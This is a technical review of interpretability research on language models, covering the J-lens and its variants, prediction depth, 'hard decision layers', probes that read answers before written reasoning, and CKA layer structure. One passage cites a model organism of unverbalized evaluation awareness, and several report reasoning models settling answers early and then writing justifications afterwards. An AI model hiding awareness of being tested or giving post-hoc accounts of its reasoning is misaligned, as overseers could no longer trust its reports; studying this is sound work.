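Some tasks don't seem to use the J-space even when it contains the relevant word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also tested a task where the model had to keep track of line length to break lines at the right width. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model was continuing the text, but they did appear when it was asked for the length and answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the answer to "65".

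To remove the J-space more generally, the researchers found the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position and removed the activation's projection onto each. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely output words, so that the ablation wouldn't just prevent the model from saying the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to almost zero. Ablation changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less.

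They then tried the ablation on fourteen tasks:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Score fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translation, sonnets |
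| Depended on whether the model could write out its steps | Maths problems (GSM8K) with written steps, which held up much better than the same problems answered directly |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs its J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. The maths result fits this well, since written steps could replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. But the rest of the table also fits a different division. The tasks the model could still do mostly let it choose from a few options or copy from a text, while the ones it failed required it to produce something itself. Trivia questions and MMLU both test factual knowledge, but performance dropped only on trivia. The two-step results are therefore better evidence about reasoning than the fourteen-task comparison.

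Other decisions depend on the part of the activation outside the J-space. In one case from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's acceptance rate was 46.7% before any change. Swapping the J-space part left it between 45.0% and 46.7%, even when that part included up to 200 vectors. Swapping everything else reduced it to zero, the same as swapping the whole activation. A random change of the same size outside the J-space reduced acceptance only to 35.0%, so disruption can't explain most of the effect. A researcher who relied on the J-lens would have missed the information this decision depended on.

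### Nanda's review and a replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, co-author of the guide to activation patching, to review the work. His *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes the swaps on two-step questions as some of the most convincing evidence, but considers a simpler explanation for them. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with a "capital city" direction in a single step, instead of computing "France" first and then "Paris". In that case, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers.

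In Claude, the swap of the intermediate step takes effect earlier, so Nanda thinks the simpler explanation is unlikely. But when he and his colleagues Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at, so the simpler explanation remains possible for those prompts.

The replication otherwise found broadly similar behaviour, with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. The similarity matters for reliability because Qwen has a different developer and training data. In his review, Nanda treats the J-lens as a rough way of reading a model's working memory, useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them. He wanted more data on how often it shows a concept that isn't there.

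### A failed replication on GPT-2

The J-lens did poorly in a replication on GPT-2 small and medium, two much older models. The first test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the lenses were practically tied, with typical ranks of 220 and 221.

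The lens was fitted on just 30 sequences, compared with 1,000 in the original work, but the small sample probably didn't cause its failure. Refitting it on 150 sequences barely changed the result, and the Qwen replication used only 25 prompts. Excluding the first 32 positions of each sequence from the average had a larger effect, improving the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did far better.

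Next-token accuracy is also the wrong test for a middle layer. "Spider" is a useful reading of the spider prompt because it isn't the next word. In the Claude models, too, the J-lens predicts the next token badly until the last few layers. A useless lens can also score well on this test. In the replication, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in Jₗ made the J-lens score best at 7 of 11 layers, because it favoured common tokens such as commas and spaces.

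The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on a second test, which used the next five tokens and so was closer to what the J-lens is for. This counts against the J-lens on GPT-2, although the logit lens is known to work unusually well on that model. But neither test checked for unspoken steps or involved swapping directions, so the replication doesn't contradict the causal results on Claude.

### One token per concept

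The J-lens has a vector for each token, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe extensions for longer phrases. This limitation may be one reason their swaps of number words often failed, because the model may represent small numbers in a way that doesn't match the tokens for them.

The model's vocabulary therefore partly determines what the lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda's group noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model processed ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues or a line that might be either prose or verse. Subtracting these tokens' directions made the model worse at identifying the context. Nanda calls these results preliminary. If the model had used an English vocabulary with no such token, the J-lens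 could not have shown this pattern directly.

The results also depend on which words the researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readings from just before a model's reply to predict whether it would produce a certain marker. Anthropic's scoring method had a median of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing (0.5), while a score based on a longer list of words reached 0.717. Someone who used only the first score might have concluded that the layer held almost no relevant information.

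### Clearer readings from early layers

In roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain something that the lens fails to find. The R-lens, from August 2026, addresses the errors that can build up as a derivative passes back through many layers, and it gives some evidence for the second explanation.

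*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which provides matching pairs of the two lenses for eight models, describes the R-lens as the same estimator with a modified backward pass. The model itself runs as usual, but the calculation of Jₗ follows three different rules:

1. When a layer divides an activation by its overall size, treat that size as a constant.
2. When a unit computes x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1, treat σ(x) as a constant.
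3. When a layer multiplies two signals, give each half of the credit.

The second rule can change the sign of an effect. At x = −2, the ordinary derivative of x · σ(x) is about −0.09, but the R-lens uses σ(−2), which is about 0.12. The R-lens therefore no longer measures the exact effect of a tiny change, and showing that its directions matter requires separate evidence.

Some of that evidence is good. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. In tests on 30 two-step questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the unstated intermediate step reduced accuracy more than deleting the J-lens direction did, except in two smaller models when the deletion covered only the first half of the layers. The R-lens had no advantage in readings from the smallest models, but its advantage generally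 grew with model size.

The J++ lens, from October 2026, changes how the average is taken. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions produce very noisy derivatives, which the J-lens counts as much as any others. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate matrix for each cluster and combine them with learned weights:

J++ₗ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ

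If each weight equaled its cluster's share of the positions, this would be the ordinary average. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so, like the J-lens, it can't adapt to the prompt.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds unspoken steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present the work as preliminary. Because its weights are learned, retraining it might also give different readings, a problem the basic J-lens avoids. For comparing lenses on shared tasks, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark designed for lenses of this kind.

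## At which layer the answer is settled

A researcher can use a lens to read a model's preferred answer at every layer and see where it stops changing. Several studies have found that this happens at a fairly regular depth, and that layer would be the closest thing to a moment of decision within a single pass. But the layer where an answer becomes readable may not be the layer where the network works it out, and much of the evidence can't be used to distinguish the two.

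### Prediction depth

Suppose a six-layer language model answers a multiple-choice question, and a lens ranks the four option letters at each layer:

| Layer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| 2 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| 3 | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| 4 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| 5 | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| 6 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 4th |

The model's final answer is B. B ranks first at layer 2 but drops to last place at layer 3, so the answer isn't settled at layer 2. B stays first from layer 5 onwards. The prediction depth is therefore 5, the earliest layer from which the top answer no longer changes. C and D still swap places at layer 6, but that doesn't affect the prediction depth.

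Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth for image classifiers. They measured it with a nearest-neighbour probe, which finds the 30 training images whose activations at a layer are closest to the new image's and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and still matches it at every later layer, counting the raw image as layer 0. Wrong answers also have a prediction depth, because the vote is compared with the network's own answer, not the correct label.

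In ResNet18, a convolutional network, answers settled earlier for typical-looking images than for mislabelled or confusing ones, and answers that settled early were more likely to be correct. Prediction depths, the layers at which answers settle, agreed closely between training runs with different seeds and between network designs, though less closely between a convolutional network and a fully connected one. An image's depth in one network also predicted how often 24 other networks would agree on its label. The same images therefore tend to settle late in every network, though not necessarily at the same layer.

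### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four language models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early guesses. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little context, so a common word is the best available guess, and later layers replace it with one that fits the context.

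The early guesses may come from the tuned lens rather than the network. A tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so when an early activation contains little information about that output, the best match comes from favouring common words. To test this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers, which is evidence against this explanation. But with the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known problems there. They are probably right, but the evidence for an early guessing stage then depends on a single kind of lens.

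The layer at which a word becomes the top prediction also depends on the word. In Pythia-6.9B, words like "the" first ranked top at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For facts whose answer takes three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The first token takes the most layers, and the rest of the name is then easy to predict. Anyone who measures where an answer settles has to specify which part of the answer they mean.

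### Gathering the options before choosing one

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as A to D for MMLU questions and "positive" or "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. The valid answers rose to the top of the lens's ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came later. On MMLU, Pythia's top letter kept switching, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, whichever answer the model finally gave.

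They then used activation patching to check for these two phases without a lens:

1. Run the model on a sentiment question and save the activation at layer l, at the position where the answer will appear.
2. Run it on an MMLU question and overwrite the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Record whether the model answers with a letter, with "positive" or "negative", or with something else.
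4. Repeat for every layer.

If the model hasn't yet gathered its options at layer l, the remaining layers can still find A to D in the MMLU prompt. If it has, the copied activation should bring the sentiment options with it. As predicted, the model still answered with a letter after a copy into an early layer, but answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative" after a copy into a late layer.

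This is good evidence that the type of answer becomes fixed partway through the network. It is weaker evidence about when the model chooses between the options, because the researchers counted "positive" and "negative" together. Copying between two MMLU questions with different answers would test the timing of that choice more directly.

The lens and the patching experiment also gave different results for one of the four models. Gupta and colleagues used the lens to predict the switch by finding the first layer where all the top tokens were valid options. This worked for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but it placed the switch too late in Llama3-8B because some of the top tokens didn't count as valid options. On the sentiment task, "neutral" ranked among them although it wasn't an option, and on MMLU one of the letters sometimes appeared in lower case.

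### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that each model settles multiple-choice answers at one particular layer. They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question. At the position just before the answer, they used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer. They then averaged, over all the questions, the rank of the letter that the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is the one where this average rank drops the most, which means that the chosen letter moves furthest towards first place. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would select the largest move away from first place.)

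These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Chosen letter's average rank, one layer earlier → at this layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
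| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

In Qwen, the answer is settled almost entirely between layers 24 and 25. At layer 24, the letter the model eventually chose had an average rank close to 2.5, the value for a random order. At layer 25, that letter ranked first for nearly every question. The ranks are better evidence of a sudden change than the accuracies, because the paper's captions are inconsistent about whether accuracy "before" the change means accuracy at the previous layer or an average over all earlier layers.

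The other models change less sharply. Llama gains another 17 percentage points by the last layer, so the layers after its hard decision layer couldn't be removed without loss, contrary to the paper's suggestion.

Under this definition, every model also has a hard decision layer, even a model that settles different questions at different layers. Suppose the chosen letter jumps from third place to first at layer 3 for one question, at layer 4 for another and at layer 5 for two more. Its average rank is 3 at layer 2, 2.5 at layer 3, 2 at layer 4 and 1 at layer 5. The largest drop is at layer 5, although half of the questions were settled before that. For a single question, the largest drop can also differ from the prediction depth. In the six-layer example above, B improves most at layer 4, from fourth place to second, but it doesn't settle in first place until layer 5.

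The layer was the same across all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it shifted from 32 to 33 for Granite and from 18 to 23 for Llama. Llama's final accuracy there was only 32%, so the questions may have been too hard to produce a clear jump. With 100 questions, the position of the largest drop is also uncertain when all the drops are small.

To see whether training moves the hard decision layer, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions per dataset. The layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases and moved from layer 23 to layer 18 in the other, Llama on SuperGPQA. They describe the layer as invariant to fine-tuning, which is nearly right, and as a property of the architecture, which this experiment cannot show. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already have the layer in place,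 and their method, LoRA, trains only a small correction to those weights. Testing whether the architecture determines the layer would require training the same architecture again from another seed.

Changing the number of options to three or five, or the labels from letters to numerals, did not change the layer where the jump occurred. The choice of labels did affect how sharp the jump was. On QASC, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, Qwen went from 31% to 70% with letters and from 31% to 73% with the labels 1 to 4. With roman numerals it went only from 27% to 57%, then rose to 77% by the last layer. The questions were the same, so some of the sharpness evidently comes from how the model handles the labels.

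### What chance accuracy leaves open

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report that accuracy before the hard decision layer is close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and infer that the model essentially selects its answer at that layer. But accuracy was sometimes higher, at 45% for Mistral on CommonsenseQA, and at 43% for Llama on QASC when the labels were 1 to 4. Even accuracy of exactly 25% wouldn't justify the inference, because the logit lens can miss an answer that a middle layer stores in different coordinates from those the last layer uses.

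A lens that scores only the answer letters can also miss an answer that the model has not yet matched to its letter. Suppose option B is "spider". The model might identify the spider as the right animal by layer 15 but match it to the letter B only at layer 25. The lens would show chance accuracy until layer 25. *The Hard Decision Layer* lists the restriction to the exact labels as a limitation, which acknowledges part of this problem.

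*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats choosing an option's content and binding it to a symbol as separate steps. It uses linear probes on each option's tokens to test whether the model encodes which option is correct before it reaches the answer position. An initial analysis of the main directions of variation found patterns consistent with a separation between correct and incorrect options. The hard decision study looked only at the last position, so it would have missed any such information in the option tokens.

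*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes earlier work that found attention heads that may carry out the second step. These "correct letter heads" attend to the option letters earlier in the prompt and promote the right one, but their behaviour doesn't fully carry over to labels other than A to D. This might explain why the jump in Qwen is less sharp with roman numerals. The model could choose the content just as early but need more layers to find the symbol.

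How accurately an answer can be read from a layer can depend heavily on the probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of probe to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from its activations at layer 32. A linear probe that read one position at a time was right 31.85% of the time, barely better than chance, while a probe that used attention to combine positions was right 87.98% of the time.

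An intervention would test the hard decision layer more directly. If probes find a direction for "this option is correct" at the option tokens, a researcher could remove it before layer 25 and check whether Qwen still picks the right letter. If accuracy fell to chance, while removing random directions had little effect, the model must have computed at least part of the answer before the lens could detect it.

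### Sudden jumps and gradual climbs

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model's answer emerges suddenly or gradually. Some studies report that predictions improve bit by bit across the layers, while others find that a few layers contribute disproportionately and produce sudden decisions (reviewed in Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*).

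Some of the disagreement could come from what researchers measure. Suppose that at layer 10 a lens gives A, C and D 26% each and B 22%, and at layer 11 it gives B 28% and the others 24% each. A plot of ranks would show B jumping from last place to first, which looks like a sudden decision, even though its probability rose by only six points. Averaging over questions can instead make sudden jumps look gradual if they happen at different layers for different questions.

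Kim and colleagues' own results are harder to explain in this way. They used the tuned lens on five language models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, and tracked the probability of the model's final answer relative to the other options. The average probability rose abruptly, so the probability must have jumped at around the same layer for many questions. This agrees with the hard decision study, although the two studies used different lenses and mostly different models.

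The jumps also came at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong. In the image classifiers, by contrast, answers that settled late were more often wrong. Kim and colleagues correlated prediction depth with error for each combination of model and dataset, counting versions with and without context separately. Of the 85 correlations, 81 were positive, so wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, but only 27 were above 0.3. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model did better. Prediction depth is therefore a poor way to detect a language model's mistakes, at least in models of this size.

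### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model that reasons in writing runs a separate pass for each token, so its answer appears at a particular position in the text as well as at a particular layer. Each position can use only what came before it, so if a lens can read the answer at the end of the question, the model can't have got it from reasoning it hasn't written yet. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-4B has to think step by step about a question whose answer is Canberra. At the question mark, the J-lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. The logit lens ranks it first only from layer 27, so the layer at which the answer becomes readable depends partly on the lens.

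Boppana and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. On MMLU, their attention probe could predict R1's final answer much better than chance from about layer 20 onwards, while the model was still processing the question. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident when the reasoning began and stayed that confident to the end. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started out much less accurate and improved gradually, so the written reasoning seems to matter more on harder questions.

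A probe strong enough to combine many positions might compute the answer itself. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance on new questions. But no probe can predict random labels on unseen questions, so the result would be the same whether or not the probe could compute answers itself. A better check was to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. On MMLU, the answers it gave when interrupted at the start of its reasoning often matched its final ones, which suggests that the model itself already had an answer by then.

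Other studies have tried to change the early answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call an external tool such as a search engine. Before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe predicted the decision with a score above 0.90 on both benchmarks (0.5 is guessing). Some of this could reflect the prompt, since a probe might do well just by detecting that none of the available tools suits the request. But adding or subtracting the average difference between "tool" and "no tool" activations reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest setting, while a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. The model often then wrote a justification for the new decision.

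Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did a similar experiment on five models that hadn't been trained specifically to reason. Just before the reasoning began, their probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on spotting anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most. Pushing activations along the probe's direction often changed the answer. But they applied the push at every later token, including the answer's tokens, so it may have acted directly on the answer rather than on an early decision. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and the push changed almost no answers.

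These probes can also mislead by detecting the option a model is about to write rather than its final answer. Just before a model writes "B", its activation must contain whatever is needed to produce "B", even if the model is only considering that option. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the upcoming option from the final answer by probing Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong option. On a synthetic reasoning task, their probe identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance level of 18.6%. The probe could not read the upcoming option at layer 16 but read it with 90.6% accuracy at layer 20, so probe accuracy can rise sharply with depth without any final decision. The hard decision study also measured activations just before the model wrote a letter, so the jump it found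 could partly reflect preparation to write that letter.

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that could read all the preceding text. The final answer was easier to read than the next option. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time over the course of the reasoning, and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A probe that was solving the questions by itself would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so the results don't show which of them caused the reversal.

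## Groups of layers with different jobs

If layers 20 to 30 all do similar work, an answer that settles at layer 25 doesn't show that layer 25 has a distinct role. Several studies have therefore looked for groups of layers that share a job, and for signs that the groups come in the same order in different models. They have found two, three or four groups, depending on what they measured.

### Comparing how two layers arrange the same items

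Comparing two layers number by number doesn't work, because the second layer may hold the same information in rotated coordinates. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each layer arranges a set of items relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The calculation has four steps:

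1. Run the same items through the network and save their activations at both layers.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation from every item's.
3. Make a table of dot products for each layer, K for the first and L for the second. The entry in row i and column j is large if items i and j lie in the same direction from the average.
4. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and find the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

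As a formula, with sums over all entries:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A value of 1 means that the layers arrange the items identically, apart from rotation and overall size. Here is an example with three photographs and two numbers per activation, after subtracting the average:

| Layer | Husky | Beagle | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) |
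| 9 | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) |

Layers 3 and 4 use different coordinates, but their dot products match (1 for husky and beagle, −2 for husky and bus), so their CKA is 1. Layer 9 groups the husky with the bus, perhaps because both photographs show snow. Multiplying its table of dot products by layer 3's, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 9. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is 6 for each table, so the CKA between layers 3 and 9 is 9/(6 × 6), or 0.25.

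Stretching activations along one direction changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because an index that ignored every reversible linear change would give the same value for any layers with at least as many independent directions as there are items. But a few directions along which activations vary widely can dominate the result.

Computing CKA for every pair of layers gives a square table. If layers 1 to 10 resemble one another, and so do layers 11 to 30, but the two groups differ, the table contains two squares of high values along its diagonal. Researchers call this block structure.

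### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues computed CKA on J-lens vectors instead of activations. CKA therefore compared how different layers arrange the vectors for tokens such as "spider" and "Rome". The table had three blocks, which the paper calls "sensory" (roughly the first third of the layers), "workspace" (a long middle block) and "motor" (a short late block).

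The boundaries are at about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, or about layers 30 and 74 in a model with 80 layers. The paper samples 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbers them from 0 to 100. The sampled layers are therefore about four percentage points apart, and the boundaries can't be more precise than that. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that skipping layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are, and that in some models the change is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks.

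Four statistics from the J-lens change at about the same depths:

| Statistic | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens's scores (how far extreme scores stand out from the rest) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
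| Share of the available dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

In one experiment, Sonnet copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, but in the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. This matches the third row, in which middle-layer readings can persist across several words while late-layer readings follow the text.

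An ablation experiment gives more direct evidence that different layers do different jobs. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that imply something without naming it, such as a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence was about or a different one. Removing the "France" vector at depths 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at depths 38 to 54 barely changed the model's answers when it was asked to name the country, but when it was asked for a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Removing another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The earlier layers therefore seem to use the vector to represent what the sentence is about, and the later ones to determine what the model will say, although both ranges are in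 the middle region.

### Blending two countries

If the middle region is where the model settles on an interpretation, an ambiguous word should stay ambiguous in the early layers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names, the vectors that enter the first layer:

blend = (1 − α) × embedding of B + α × embedding of A

They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the blended word. For each sentence, they increased α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation h had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

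share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer only passes on the blend, α = 0.4 should give a share of about 0.4, and the early layers did roughly this. From a depth of about 38, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly when α crossed a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it independently supports the first boundary.

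The switch became sharper over many layers, though. The range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% shrank mostly between depths 21 and 42, so depth 38 is nearer the end of the change than the start. At the α that was most ambiguous on average for each pair, the shares clustered around 0.5 early in the network. By about halfway, the shares for the J-space part of the activation had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many of those for the rest of the activation were still near 0.5. Both sets of shares had split by the middle of the workspace region.

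In neuroscience, "ignition" is a sudden, all-or-nothing response in the brain when a stimulus becomes conscious. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss whether the model has anything similar. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory that inspired the work. They wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", then added a note that the new experiment, which blended two words, showed a quick transition to one interpretation. They had suggested a different test, in which the strength of a single stimulus varies, such as the contrast of an image.

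The comparison with the brain is also imperfect, because a person at the threshold can give either response to the same stimulus on different trials, while a language model should compute essentially the same activation every time it receives the same blend in the same sentence. The two groups of shares therefore probably reflect differences between the sentences. The experiment shows that the model resolves the ambiguity and roughly where it does so, but not that the word has entered a shared store, because many layers that each amplify a small difference could also produce a sharp threshold.

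### Whether the early region is really empty

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the weak readings in early layers may be an artefact of the lens, because the average derivative may be a poor guide so far from the output. The blocks in the CKA table are consistent with either a faulty lens or empty layers. The last row of the table of statistics is a reason to suspect the lens, because if the vectors for all tokens lie in a few dimensions, the lens can't separate many concepts, whatever the layer contains. The R-lens's clearer early readings are another reason. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds that a failure of the J-lens can reveal something about a model's architecture, because the lens is computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained on its outputs.

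Other lenses don't settle the question. In the first third of Sonnet's layers, the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens almost never agreed on the top token. The tuned lens's learned matrix left activations almost unchanged there, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from a learned vector that is the same for every input. If this also holds in the models Gupta and colleagues studied, the common words they found in early layers came largely from that vector, which would weaken the case for an early guessing stage.

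Gurnee and colleagues also found a change near the first boundary using only the model's weights. They measured how unevenly attention heads in adjacent layers respond to the directions in which individual feed-forward neurons write to the residual stream. The unevenness rose moderately at the start of the middle region and soon fell again. Together with the blending experiment, this suggests that something in the model changes around that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty.

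### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) divided the layers of language models into four stages. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

1. Detokenization: the first layers combine tokens that belong to one word or name. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
2. Feature engineering: the model builds up features of the text, such as facts about a person it mentions. Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next word.
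3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, the model turns these features into candidates for the next word. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and are most numerous at about 85% of depth.
4. Residual sharpening: in the last few layers, neurons that lower tokens' scores outnumber those that raise them.

The final stage resembles the late region in Sonnet, but the other boundaries don't match. Sonnet's change at 38% would fall within feature engineering, and the change Lad and colleagues place at the halfway point would fall within Sonnet's middle region. The models and the measurements both differ, so either could explain the mismatch. Lad and colleagues also caution that their stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, not the path of any one token.

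They also deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models without retraining. The altered model's top prediction typically still matched the original's 72% to 95% of the time, but deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, while GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

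Belrose and colleagues had similarly found in their own deletion tests that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other had a barely noticeable effect. They point to earlier work on image classifiers, in which networks with a residual stream tolerated the loss of a layer but convolutional networks without a residual stream did not.

These tests support a special role for the first layer and, in Pythia, the last. They provide little evidence for the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, because deleting layers on either side does little harm. The evidence for that boundary comes from the logit lens and neuron counts.

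### What order means when neighbours can swap

Let f(h) be what one layer adds to the residual stream h, and g(h) what the next one adds. The two possible orders give

f first: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

g first: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If neither layer responds much to what the other adds, both results are close to h + f(h) + g(h), and the order hardly matters. This happens when the additions are small or lie in directions the other layer doesn't use. The two layers then work more or less in parallel, although the network runs them one after the other. Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swapping layers as evidence that some operations can happen in either order, but say this needs more experiments.

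When neighbouring layers can be swapped harmlessly, finding one feature at layer 14 and another at layer 15 is little evidence of how the model computes them. A difference between layers 5 and 25 can still be meaningful, because a layer that can swap with its neighbour can't necessarily move twenty places. Swapping the hard decision layer with its neighbour would also be a useful test. If the model's answers didn't change, the layer's exact number would matter less than its approximate depth.

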